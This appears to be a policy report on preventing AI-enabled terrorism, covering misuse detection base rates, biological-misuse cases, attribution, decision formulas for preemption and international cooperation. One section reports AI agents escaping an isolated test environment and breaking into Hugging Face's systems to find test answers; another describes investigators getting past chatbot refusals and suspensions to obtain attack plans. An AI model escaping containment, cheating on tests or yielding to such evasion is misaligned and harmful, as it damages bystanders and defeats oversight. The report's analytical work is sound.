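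Stealing model weights from a company may leave traces there, such as unusual logins or a very large outgoing file transfer. The theft is harder to spot if the thief is an employee who normally handles the weights. Afterward, a chip seller or cloud provider might still notice someone buying or renting the hardware that a very large model needs.

Training an advanced model from scratch is the easiest route to detect, because chip sellers, cloud providers and governments that track chips might all notice computing on that scale. Distillation, in which developers train a model on a better model's answers, is cheaper but leaves records with the better model's owner. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. A militant group that wanted to copy one narrow skill would need far fewer exchanges and would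 be harder to detect.

### A hundred plotters among 100 million users

Even a company that sees everything has to find a few plotters among many ordinary users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 100 million users, of whom 100 are plotting a mass-casualty attack, and that its detector catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 other users, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

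The company now has its staff review every flag. If they keep 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones, 81 plotters remain among about 1,081 people, or 7.5 percent. Nineteen plotters have escaped detection, and 1,000 innocent people are still under suspicion. Closing all 1,081 accounts would inconvenience the innocent people, but sending armed police to their homes would cause a scandal.

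In general, if N is the number of users, n the number of plotters, s the share of plotters that the detector catches and f the share of innocent users that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = (s × n) ÷ (s × n + f × (N − n))

Because innocent users outnumber plotters a million to one, the share of innocent users flagged matters far more than the share of plotters caught. A detector that caught every plotter but also flagged 0.1 percent of innocent users would still produce only one real case in about 1,000 flags. Cutting false alarms to 0.01 percent would raise that to about one in 110, even if the detector missed a tenth of plotters.

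The second review may also be less accurate than the example assumes, because the innocent people the detector flags are those who most resemble plotters, such as virology students, chemists and thriller writers. If reviewers keep 10 percent of them flagged instead of 1 percent, real cases fall to 0.8 percent of everyone still flagged. Reviewers do best when they draw on different evidence, such as purchase records, instead of rereading the same conversation.

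Searching a smaller population also helps. If 50 of the plotters are among 100,000 users who ask about advanced virology, the original detector would find 45 of them along with about 100 innocent people, so 31 percent of the users it flagged would be plotters. But this search would miss the other 50 plotters, and the detector would probably make more mistakes among biologists than among the general public. Anthropic reports that a search of this kind, covering 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

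Companies also need to know which behaviour to look for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It gave each a score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, or about 8 percent of the variation), and the number of attack techniques was an equally poor predictor. The strongest marker of a high score was the use of AI to move through a network after breaking in. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

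That gap is modest, and Anthropic devised the scale itself. The sample also included only accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious, so the analysis can help rank such accounts but cannot show how often the same marker would flag security professionals paid to test company networks.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The project aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access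 to Claude from regions where the company does not offer it.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that their help was mainly clerical. In the third case, a reseller's customer had a much stronger model, Opus 5, draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, and the filter did not block the request.

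The remaining cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, and the stated goals included new painkillers. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic could not establish what any of this work was for. Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Research that shows how a virus evades immunity can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Asking the scientists might not settle the question. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom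 believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Secrecy is also ambiguous evidence, because anyone in a region that Anthropic does not serve has to disguise their location to use Claude.

Anthropic banned the accounts anyway. It did not have to prove bad intent, because the users had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. A mistaken ban would also do less harm than a missed weapons programme, since a scientist would lose a useful tool but the programme could kill many people. But Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and said it was not claiming that anyone had intended harm.

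Anthropic could not have used the regional rule to ban a plotter in London or Chicago. These users also had laboratories and, in several cases, state support, so the cases are weak evidence of whether terrorist groups are pursuing biological weapons. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Without the names, outsiders cannot check either description. A lone attacker may be easier to judge, since Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users.

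### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

Investigators of cyberattacks used to treat skill as a clue to identity. Custom-made tools and many simultaneous victims suggested a state or a large gang, because few others had the staff for such an operation. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its cases include a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator, all of whom sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Much of the technique now comes from free software for running AI agents. A government that took skill as proof of a state's involvement could retaliate against the wrong country.

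Other clues remain useful. Anthropic linked one operation to Russian espionage through an operator's language and online alias, the choice of targets, and methods that matched public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. A French-speaking extortionist accidentally exposed the address of one of their servers. Such clues depend on habits and mistakes, and an impostor can imitate some of them. Suspects may also exaggerate. The drone developers claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and concluded that they were freelancers.

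The owner of a suspicious account may be a victim. One group of extortionists stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI provider's records would have pointed first to the key's owner.

### Tracing a terrorist attack to a state

A threat against a state sponsor works only if the sponsor expects the victim to trace the attack back to it. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not remain anonymous. Since no such attack has happened, they began by studying conventional terrorism. Their data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*

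Attribution rates rose with the death toll. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the rate was 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. It was 97 percent (36 of 37) for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

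Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that governments look harder for the culprit when an attack is worse. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies more than laboratory analysis of bomb material. Investigators also cannot rely on attackers to claim responsibility. Wright (2025), in *Why Do Terrorists Claim Credit?*, puts the share of attacks that anyone claimed at about 14.5 percent by 2004.

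After identifying the group, investigators need to identify its sponsor. Lieber and Press reason that a state would trust only a group it had worked with for years. Few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material for one was Pakistan, so investigators would start with a very short list. Fear of a secret transfer helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lieber and Press conclude that this fear does not warrant such military action, because a state that expects to be found out will not hand over the weapon.

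The 97 percent figure rests on only 37 attacks, so the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent. An attribution in the database also usually means that press reports named a group, which is a lower standard than a government should want before going to war. *Article Review 25* (Leah 2013) points out that the argument assumes a state supplied the material, when it might have come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft a more realistic danger than a deliberate transfer. When a reader in the discussion below *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press 2013) asked whether a state could blame rogue officials, Press replied that no leader would stake his life on his enemies' mercy. That is a good answer to a planned deception, but not to the case of a government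 that has really lost control of a weapon.

The first half of the argument carries over well to an AI-assisted bombing that kills 100 people in a Western city. Investigators could still trace the bombers through phone records, purchases and acquaintances, even if an AI wrote their instructions. It carries over less well to cyberattacks, most of which kill nobody and would attract less investigative effort. After a biological attack, investigators might not know to look for a culprit. Chikungunya, for example, circulates naturally, so a deliberate release could look like an ordinary outbreak.

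Tracing an attack to a state sponsor is mostly impractical for AI. Few states have nuclear material, so the list of possible suppliers is short, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Finding one on an attacker's laptop would reveal almost nothing about a sponsor. If the attacker had stolen weights, the developer might recognise them, but that would show whom they were stolen from, not necessarily which state passed them on. Tracing becomes easier when a sponsor also supplies something rare, such as missile parts or a particular strain of a pathogen. A government can credibly threaten states over such supplies, but should not count on the same threats to deter a state from giving AI help alone.

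### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It suggested that the agents ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Either type of model would be consistent with an attack by a criminal gang or a hostile state.

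Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, in which the company treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

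The two companies attributed the break-in by comparing private records. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its own agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from a storage account that the agents had used at an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since an outsider could have hacked OpenAI and attacked from there.

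If Hugging Face, or a government acting for it, had struck back on 14 July at the machines the attack seemed to come from, it would have hit a bystander. The agents had launched part of the attack from a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The customer had left the workspace open to anyone on the internet, according to Modal's technology chief (quoted in Willison, 2026). Wiping the outside storage account could have destroyed the files that later let the companies match their records. If a government had blamed a foreign gang and sabotaged its servers, OpenAI's agents would have carried on, because they were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A mistake with missiles is worse, as the disputed American strike on the El Shifa factory in Sudan in 1998 illustrates.

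One clue pointed away from ordinary criminals. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. But a foreign intelligence service might have behaved the same way. Even after OpenAI came forward, the companies initially gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that on 30 July Hugging Face also had to correct its attribution concerning a third party, the maintainers of the hacking test, who had played no part in running it.

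A hostile group would not search its own records and telephone the victim, so investigators will often need longer than the roughly nine days they needed in this case. But Hugging Face was able to protect itself before it knew who the attacker was. By 16 July it had closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

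## Comparing early action with waiting

Unlike replacing stolen credentials, as Hugging Face did, a raid or an arrest accuses someone. Before ordering either, a government has to decide how strong its suspicion must be, which depends on the harm it fears, how well early action works and how much damage a mistake would do.

### The decision formula

If a suspect has a probability p of attacking when nobody intervenes, and the attack would do harm H, the expected harm is p × H. If early action stops a share s of such attacks, it prevents p × H × s on average. Waiting also prevents some attacks, because the threat of punishment and visible safeguards deter a share d of plotters. Early action therefore prevents p × H × (s − d) more harm on average than waiting does.

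Acting also has costs. C is the cost of the operation itself, such as police time. F is the harm done if the suspect is innocent, which has a probability of 1 − p. B is the harm from backlash, meaning the reprisals and recruitment that the action provokes. Acting early is better when

p × H × (s − d) > C + (1 − p) × F + B

The letters have new meanings here. In the attacker's own calculation, p was the chance of success and B its value.

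Suppose, with invented values throughout, that police are thinking of raiding a suspect's home. The attack would do 1,000 units of harm, which could stand for millions of dollars if the government is willing to put a price on deaths. Raids stop 60 percent of attacks and deterrence stops 20 percent. A raid costs 5 units, does 20 units of harm to an innocent suspect and provokes 10 units of backlash. It is worthwhile if

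p × 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.2) > 5 + (1 − p) × 20 + 10

which simplifies to 420 × p > 35, or p above about 8.3 percent. In the earlier example of an AI company searching for plotters, 7.5 percent of the users still under suspicion after staff review were real plotters. Raiding one of them would prevent 30 units of harm on average and cost 33.5, so the police should not do it on that evidence alone.

The company could instead suspend the account until the user proves who they are. This stops only 30 percent of attacks, since many plotters will go elsewhere. But it costs 0.1 units, does 0.5 units of harm to an innocent user and provokes no backlash. The threshold is then about 0.6 percent, and the company can reasonably suspend every account that its staff still suspect.

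An action that is better than waiting may still be worse than a milder action. At a suspicion of 9 percent, the raid has a net benefit of 2.8 units, compared with 8.4 for the suspension. If the authorities can choose only one, the raid becomes the better choice when suspicion reaches about 10.8 percent.

The threshold also depends on how easily threats deter the suspect. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, argues that worse odds of success do not deter suicide attackers or the leaders who send them, so a government can stop them only by capturing or killing them. If d is therefore zero, the threshold for a raid falls to 5.6 percent, and the 7.5 percent suspicion is enough. Sandler's claim is probably too strong, because Davis and Jenkins found that even hardened terrorists dislike the risk of failure. For a profit-seeking gang with d at 0.4, the threshold rises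 to 15.9 percent, and if deterrence stops as many attacks as the raid would, no amount of suspicion justifies the raid.

### Investigating before acting

The police can also use the time before an attack to learn more. Suppose a suspect has a 7.5 percent chance of being a plotter, and the police discreetly check the suspect's purchases and travel, using checks that flag 90 percent of real plotters and 10 percent of innocent people. If the checks flag the suspect, the probability rises to 42 percent. Otherwise it falls to 0.9 percent, which is too low to justify a raid but high enough to justify suspending an account.

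Raiding only the confirmed suspects yields an average net benefit of about 23 units per person investigated, before subtracting the cost of the checks, whereas raiding everyone at once loses 3.5 units per person. A plotter may strike or disappear during the delay, but in this example more than four in five would have to do so before the checks became pointless.

Checking helps much less when the suspicion is already strong. At 50 percent, an immediate raid is worth 175 units and a raid after confirmation is worth 171.5, because the checks wrongly clear a tenth of the plotters. Checking is not an option when an attack is imminent. If a cell is loading a weapon into a van, police who wait for better evidence will probably get it too late.

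### When the possible harm is enormous

If H is large enough, it can justify acting on almost any suspicion. If the attack would do 100,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the threshold for a raid falls to just under 0.09 percent. That is slightly below the share of real plotters among all the users the company's detector flagged, before anyone reviewed the flags. Under the formula, police should therefore raid about 100,000 homes to reach 90 plotters. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the formula or the numbers.

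American officials faced a version of this problem after September 2001, when they received intelligence that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance this was true, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response.

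A small chance of a huge loss can justify action, as the doctrine holds. At a suspicion of 1 percent, the raid in the example is worthwhile if the attack would do more than 8,700 units of harm. But treating 1 percent as certainty multiplies the expected benefit by 100. It also removes the harm to innocent people from the calculation, because 1 − p becomes zero, so a government that reasons this way has no basis for choosing a discreet inquiry over a war.

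The arithmetic is also hard to trust when H is very large. The values for a single raid do not hold for 100,000 raids. If the backlash per raid rose from 10 units to just 12, the mass raids would no longer be worthwhile, and the real increase would surely be much greater. Analysts can also rarely tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance, and when H is large enough, that difference determines whether acting early is worthwhile.

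Early action can itself cause a catastrophe. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons in 2001, so an attack on its scientists might have started a war or helped extremists take power. If an operation has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, the backlash term includes 0.001 × H and grows with H, as the benefit does. If s − d is 0.4, the threshold cannot fall below 0.25 percent, however large H is.

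The problem remains, because a contagious pathogen could do enormous harm and an arrest is unlikely to start a war. A low threshold for arrest is correct in such a case. But a large H also lowers the threshold for an identity check or a quiet inquiry, which the authorities can use on many suspects without raiding anyone's home.

### Attempts, success and severity

H combines the chance that an attack succeeds with the damage if it does. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, separate the two. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war could matter nearly as much as great-power war as a source of catastrophe. For terrorism they use the standard breakdown

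expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state groups try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm done by a successful one. The decision formula applies the same idea to a single suspect, where p is the chance of an attempt and H is the success rate times the severity. In the example, H is 1,000 units, which could be a 5 percent chance of doing 20,000 units of damage. If AI doubled the success rate, H would double too, and the chance of an attempt needed to justify a raid would fall from 8.3 to 4.3 percent. The police would then have grounds to raid the suspect whose chance is 7.5 percent, although they know nothing new about that person.

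Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely three developments are to increase each part. In the table, the first rating is for the near term and the second is for a future with more advanced AI.

| Development | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely; unlikely | Likely; highly likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Realistic possibility; likely | Realistic possibility; likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility |
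| AI helps groups to work together | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility |

The ratings measure confidence that a number will rise, not how much it will rise, so they can't go directly into the formula. They are also based on the assumption that non-state groups get access to capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues are least confident about cooperation between groups, where they found no precedent for AI enabling something previously infeasible.

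The evidence on war zones is mostly about drones. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel-linked operatives reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly combat drones, but those reports came after the growth in attacks. Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, not AI, has spread so far. On planning, they note that decades of freely available bomb manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks. But a manual cannot answer follow-up questions, and a human mentor who can might be an informer. An AI model can answer them without involving another person.

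The three parts being multiplied can affect one another, because a group that expects a better chance of success has more reason to try. If AI doubled the success rate and this led 50% more groups to make an attempt, the expected harm would triple.

### Backlash and the severity of the response

The raid example used a fixed figure for backlash, but backlash depends partly on how harshly a government acts. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) summarises a 2004 model by Rosendorff and Sandler in which the government first chooses how hard to hit a terrorist group, and the group then chooses how large an attack to make. Harsh measures create grievances that help the group recruit, which makes very large attacks easier to mount. Measures that are too weak leave the group with the means for such attacks, so the best response lies somewhere in between.

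Under the decision formula, a harsher measure is worthwhile only if the extra attacks it stops outweigh the extra backlash and other drawbacks. Suppose a suspicion has a 20 percent chance of being correct, and police could raid a whole neighbourhood instead of one house, raising s from 0.6 to 0.7. With H at 1,000, the wider raid prevents another 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 20 units of harm. If it also raises backlash from 10 units to 50, the extra 40 units exceed that gain, and the wider raid is a mistake even though it stops more attacks by the original suspects.

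Backlash can come from people with no part in the plot. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, list other terrorist groups, sympathetic members of the public and state sponsors as sources. They also describe cases in which backlash faded, as it did within about a year of the 1986 US raid on Libya. But recruits may stay with a group long after the reprisals stop, so a fair estimate of B should include how long the reaction lasts as well as its peak.

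Backlash against early action matters most when the target is a movement with a population to recruit from. Few people will retaliate over the arrest of a lone attacker whom nobody admires, and suspending an account will seldom lead anyone to turn to violence.

### Why countries leave the work to each other

The comparison so far assumes that the government that acts receives all the benefit. When a group threatens two countries equally, each may count only its own half of the harm. If one country carries out the raid and bears all its costs, the level of suspicion it needs to justify the raid rises from 8.3 to 15.9 percent. At a suspicion of 12 percent, the raid would benefit the two countries together, but neither would carry it out alone.

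Economists have studied this problem since well before the current concern about AI, but they use some terms differently from this report. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, compare "deterrence" with "pre-emption", but by deterrence they mean hardening, which covers barriers, guards and other measures that make a target harder to attack. Here, hardening is a form of defence that may also deter by denial. Their comparison does not test threats of punishment, and they use preemption in its broad sense.

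Their main finding is that countries usually supply too little preemption. A country that weakens a common enemy protects every other target, so the other targets have a reason to let it do the work. Hardening targets at home deflects the threat, which can leave neighbours worse off. Sandler's earlier paper shows the difference with two small games. In the first, a country that preempts gives up 6 units, and each country gains 4. In the second, a country that hardens its targets gains 6, but each country loses 4, because hardening costs money and attacks move elsewhere.

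| What the two countries do | Result of preemption | Result of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| One acts alone | −2 for it, 4 for the other | 2 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both act | 2 for each | −2 for each |

In the preemption game, a country does better by staying out, whatever the other does. Acting alone would bring it −2 instead of 0, and joining in when the other acts would bring 2 instead of 4. So neither acts, although both would gain if both did. In the hardening game, each country does better by hardening, whatever the other does, so both harden and end up worse off than if neither had.

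Sandler and Siqueira also let each country choose between preempting, hardening and doing nothing. Both harden, which gives the lowest combined payoff of the nine possible outcomes. With the numbers above, a country would prefer preempting only if its own action were worth more than 8 to it, instead of 4. That may well be true of a country that attracts most of the attacks. *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2009) adds that the country that preempts is likely to be the one with long borders and large interests abroad, because hardening is expensive for it and attacks that move to another country still hurt its people. It may preempt even when the other country could do so more cheaply. This prediction fits the United States after September 2001, but Bandyopadhyay and Sandler built the model later, with that case in mind.

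Sandler and Siqueira find that having one country take the lead usually worsens the shortage of preemption. If the leader knows that others will do less when it does more, it has a reason to hold back and leave more of the work to them. Leadership can reduce excessive hardening, however, because a country that expects its new barriers to prompt more barriers abroad has a reason to build fewer.

Backlash adds to the shortage of action, because reprisals may fall on the country that acted while the benefits spread to everyone. *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation* (Siqueira and Sandler, 2007) models two threatened countries whose voters choose the politicians who will decide on countermeasures. Voters in each country want the other to do more of the work and attract the reprisals, so the two countries do too little against the terrorists.

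There is evidence that hardening some targets moves attacks to others. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, hijackings fell sharply after American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, while other hostage-takings rose. The attacks that replaced hijackings were mainly kidnappings, which caused more casualties. Closing an AI account likewise moves the threat elsewhere if the user switches to a foreign model.

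### When more terrorism justifies more preemption

*Deterrence, Preemption and Panic* (Das and Roy Chowdhury, 2008) criticises models that assume how terrorists will react instead of working it out. In its model, countries first choose how much to preempt and how much to harden their defences, and a terrorist organisation then decides how much effort to put into attacking each country. The organisation wants to do as much damage as possible for its money, including by causing public fear.

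In this model, hardening in one country can either deflect attacks to other countries or reduce them everywhere. For example, an organisation might train attackers for several countries at one camp. If the camp is crowded, hardening in one country frees places for attackers bound for another. But if the cost per attacker falls as the camp grows, training fewer attackers for one country makes attacks on the others more expensive, so those decline too.

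Das and Roy Chowdhury also argue that a country should preempt more against a stronger organisation only if each additional unit of terrorist effort does more damage than the one before. Damage per unit could rise because fear builds on itself, or fall because greater effort is easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first three units of effort cause damage of 10, 8 and 6. When the organisation grows from two units to three, preventing the last unit saves 6 instead of 8, so preemption becomes less valuable. If the three units cause damage of 10, 15 and 20, preventing the last one saves 20 instead of 15, so more preemption is rational. Hardening increases in both cases.

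Between these cases, the model has a "brink of panic", where the organisation is indifferent between a small campaign and a much larger one. A slight cut in preemption by any country would set off the larger campaign, so every country has a strong reason to keep up its share, even without a formal agreement. If the organisation grows stronger, the countries preempt more. Away from such points, countries that cooperate preempt more and harden less than they would separately.

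These results rest on assumptions rather than measurements of fear, and the model treats all target countries as equally attractive. They still show why a rise in terrorism does not by itself justify more preemption. If a group uses AI to carry out more small bombings against a public that has grown used to them, spending on protection may be better than preemption. But if AI helps the group get closer to a pathogen, the last step could do far more damage than all the earlier ones, and preventing that step becomes more valuable as the group advances.

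### Whether the United States and China would share the work

American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models, so cooperation between their governments would cover much of the supply. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Chan argues that the two governments share an interest in stopping AI-enabled attacks by non-state groups. He proposes common safety guidelines for models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency channels between the governments.

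The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a group seeks out the least restrictive model in either country. If only American companies tighten their rules, plotters can switch to Chinese models and still attack the United States. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adopting strict rules costs a country 2 units in lost business, and that each country receives a benefit of 5 only if both adopt them. Each then gains 3 if both adopt the rules, while a country that adopts them alone loses 2. Unlike in Sandler's preemption game, each country does best to adopt the rules if it expects the other to. But if a country could win 4 units of business from its rival's customers by staying lax, it would prefer that to the 3 from cooperating. Agreement is therefore easier on narrow rules about weapons, which sacrifice little business, than on broad restrictions. This supports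 the view of Qi Haotian, another contributor, that cooperation should begin with specific high-risk uses.

Sharing information is more delicate. Sandler warns that partial cooperation can backfire. If governments learn which country terrorists most want to attack but do not coordinate their defences, each may spend even more on diverting the attack elsewhere. Chan mainly wants the governments to share information about suspects' methods and possible identities, which could help either of them stop a group altogether. But they would first have to agree on whom to pursue. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which China blames for attacks in Xinjiang, from one of its terrorism lists. Each government might also fear that the other would use the information against dissidents or to learn how its own AI companies monitor users.

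An emergency channel has fewer of these problems. Chan imagines a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. A quick call could prevent retaliation against the wrong government, which both governments would want to avoid. The call would work only if the government under attack believed the denial, so Chan suggests strengthening the channel through regular exchanges in calmer times.

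Sharing may be harder for rivals than for the countries in Sandler's games, which are indifferent to each other's losses. A government might quietly welcome a gang that mostly robs its rival's companies. Zheng Lefeng replies that the two countries face similar threats and would be limiting what non-state groups can get, not each other's AI development. This is more convincing for a contagious disease, which would soon reach both countries, than for cyberattacks that spare one of them. O'Hanlon, the other American contributor, doubts that information sharing and safety standards will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

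Qi recommends small, repeated steps that build trust, and the games partly support this. With the payoffs in the table, a country that lets its partner preempt alone gains 4 once, then nothing if the partner stops cooperating, while a country that cooperates gains 2 each round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if both countries expect it to last more than two rounds on average. Sandler thinks governments often fail to meet this condition because they look no further than the next election, whereas terrorist groups expect to need one another for years.

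Even close cooperation between the two governments would leave gaps. Zheng points out that controls on nuclear weapons relied on scarce materials, national obligations and a strong consensus among the major powers, while AI is cheap to copy and widely sold. He wants bilateral understandings to grow into international rules through the United Nations. Progress had been slow when he wrote. The governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement he calls largely symbolic.

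## Cutting off access to AI models

A company that runs an AI model can act against a suspicious user the same day, without a warrant or military force, whatever the United States and China agree. Its measures range from refusing a single request to withholding a model's weights, which affects everyone who would have run the model privately.

| Measure | Whom it stops | How fast it works | Can the company undo it? |
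|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a request | People who ask openly or give up easily | Within seconds | Yes, by changing the model or its filters |
| The company bans an account | That user, until they find another way in | Within minutes of the decision, but usually after some misuse | Yes, on appeal |
| The company checks identities or reserves its strongest models for approved users | People who cannot pass as legitimate customers | Before the first dangerous request | Yes |
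| Companies share information about threats | Users who move to another participating company | Hours to weeks | Only partly, because others may keep acting on a false report |
| The developer secures its weights | Thieves and disloyal employees | Only if the security is in place before the theft | It can relax the security, but cannot recover stolen weights |
| The developer keeps its weights private | Everyone who wants to run the model unsupervised | At once for a new model, never for one already released | Yes, by releasing the weights later |

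### How well refusals hold

Refusals work best against users who state a harmful purpose. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) covers a test of 134 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. The researchers gave the models 627 requests for information that someone planning an attack would need. The models gave a usable response in just under 2 percent of cases when users said they were terrorists and in 16.9 percent when users claimed a legitimate professional reason, although the models could not check either claim.

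Eighty-one models, or three in five, failed the test. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for consistency in refusing. Another 51 gave some useful advice, and the other two passed provisionally. Anthropic made both, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

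This is a strict standard. If every request counted, a model that fully answered only one in 1,000 requests would still have a 47 percent chance of giving at least one complete answer in 627 requests. But a plotter can ask hundreds of questions and may need only one good answer. A more serious limitation is that Tech Against Terrorism measured whether a model provided what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it.

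The organisation's pilot test, published in July 2026, came closer to measuring uplift. Hadley (2026) reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that his researchers compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web in a similar time. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond the search results. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Boko Haram's AI units wanted help with both. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which wants governments and developers to fund benchmarks like its own, so he has an interest in the subject.

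### The GAO's covert test

Someone who keeps trying after a refusal can get more help from a model. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes two scenarios: a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. They triggered safeguards such as refusals or account suspensions on every platform, but got past them every time and had a usable plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

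GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect. But MeriTalk notes that the investigators assembled the plans using outside sources and their own experience as well as the platforms' output. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from.

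Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI and so could not measure uplift. This is a serious gap. GAO says the platforms took hours instead of weeks or months to combine information that was not new, but nobody timed investigators doing the same task with a search engine. Anthropic also pointed out that the platforms faced different scenarios, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare them or reach statistical significance.

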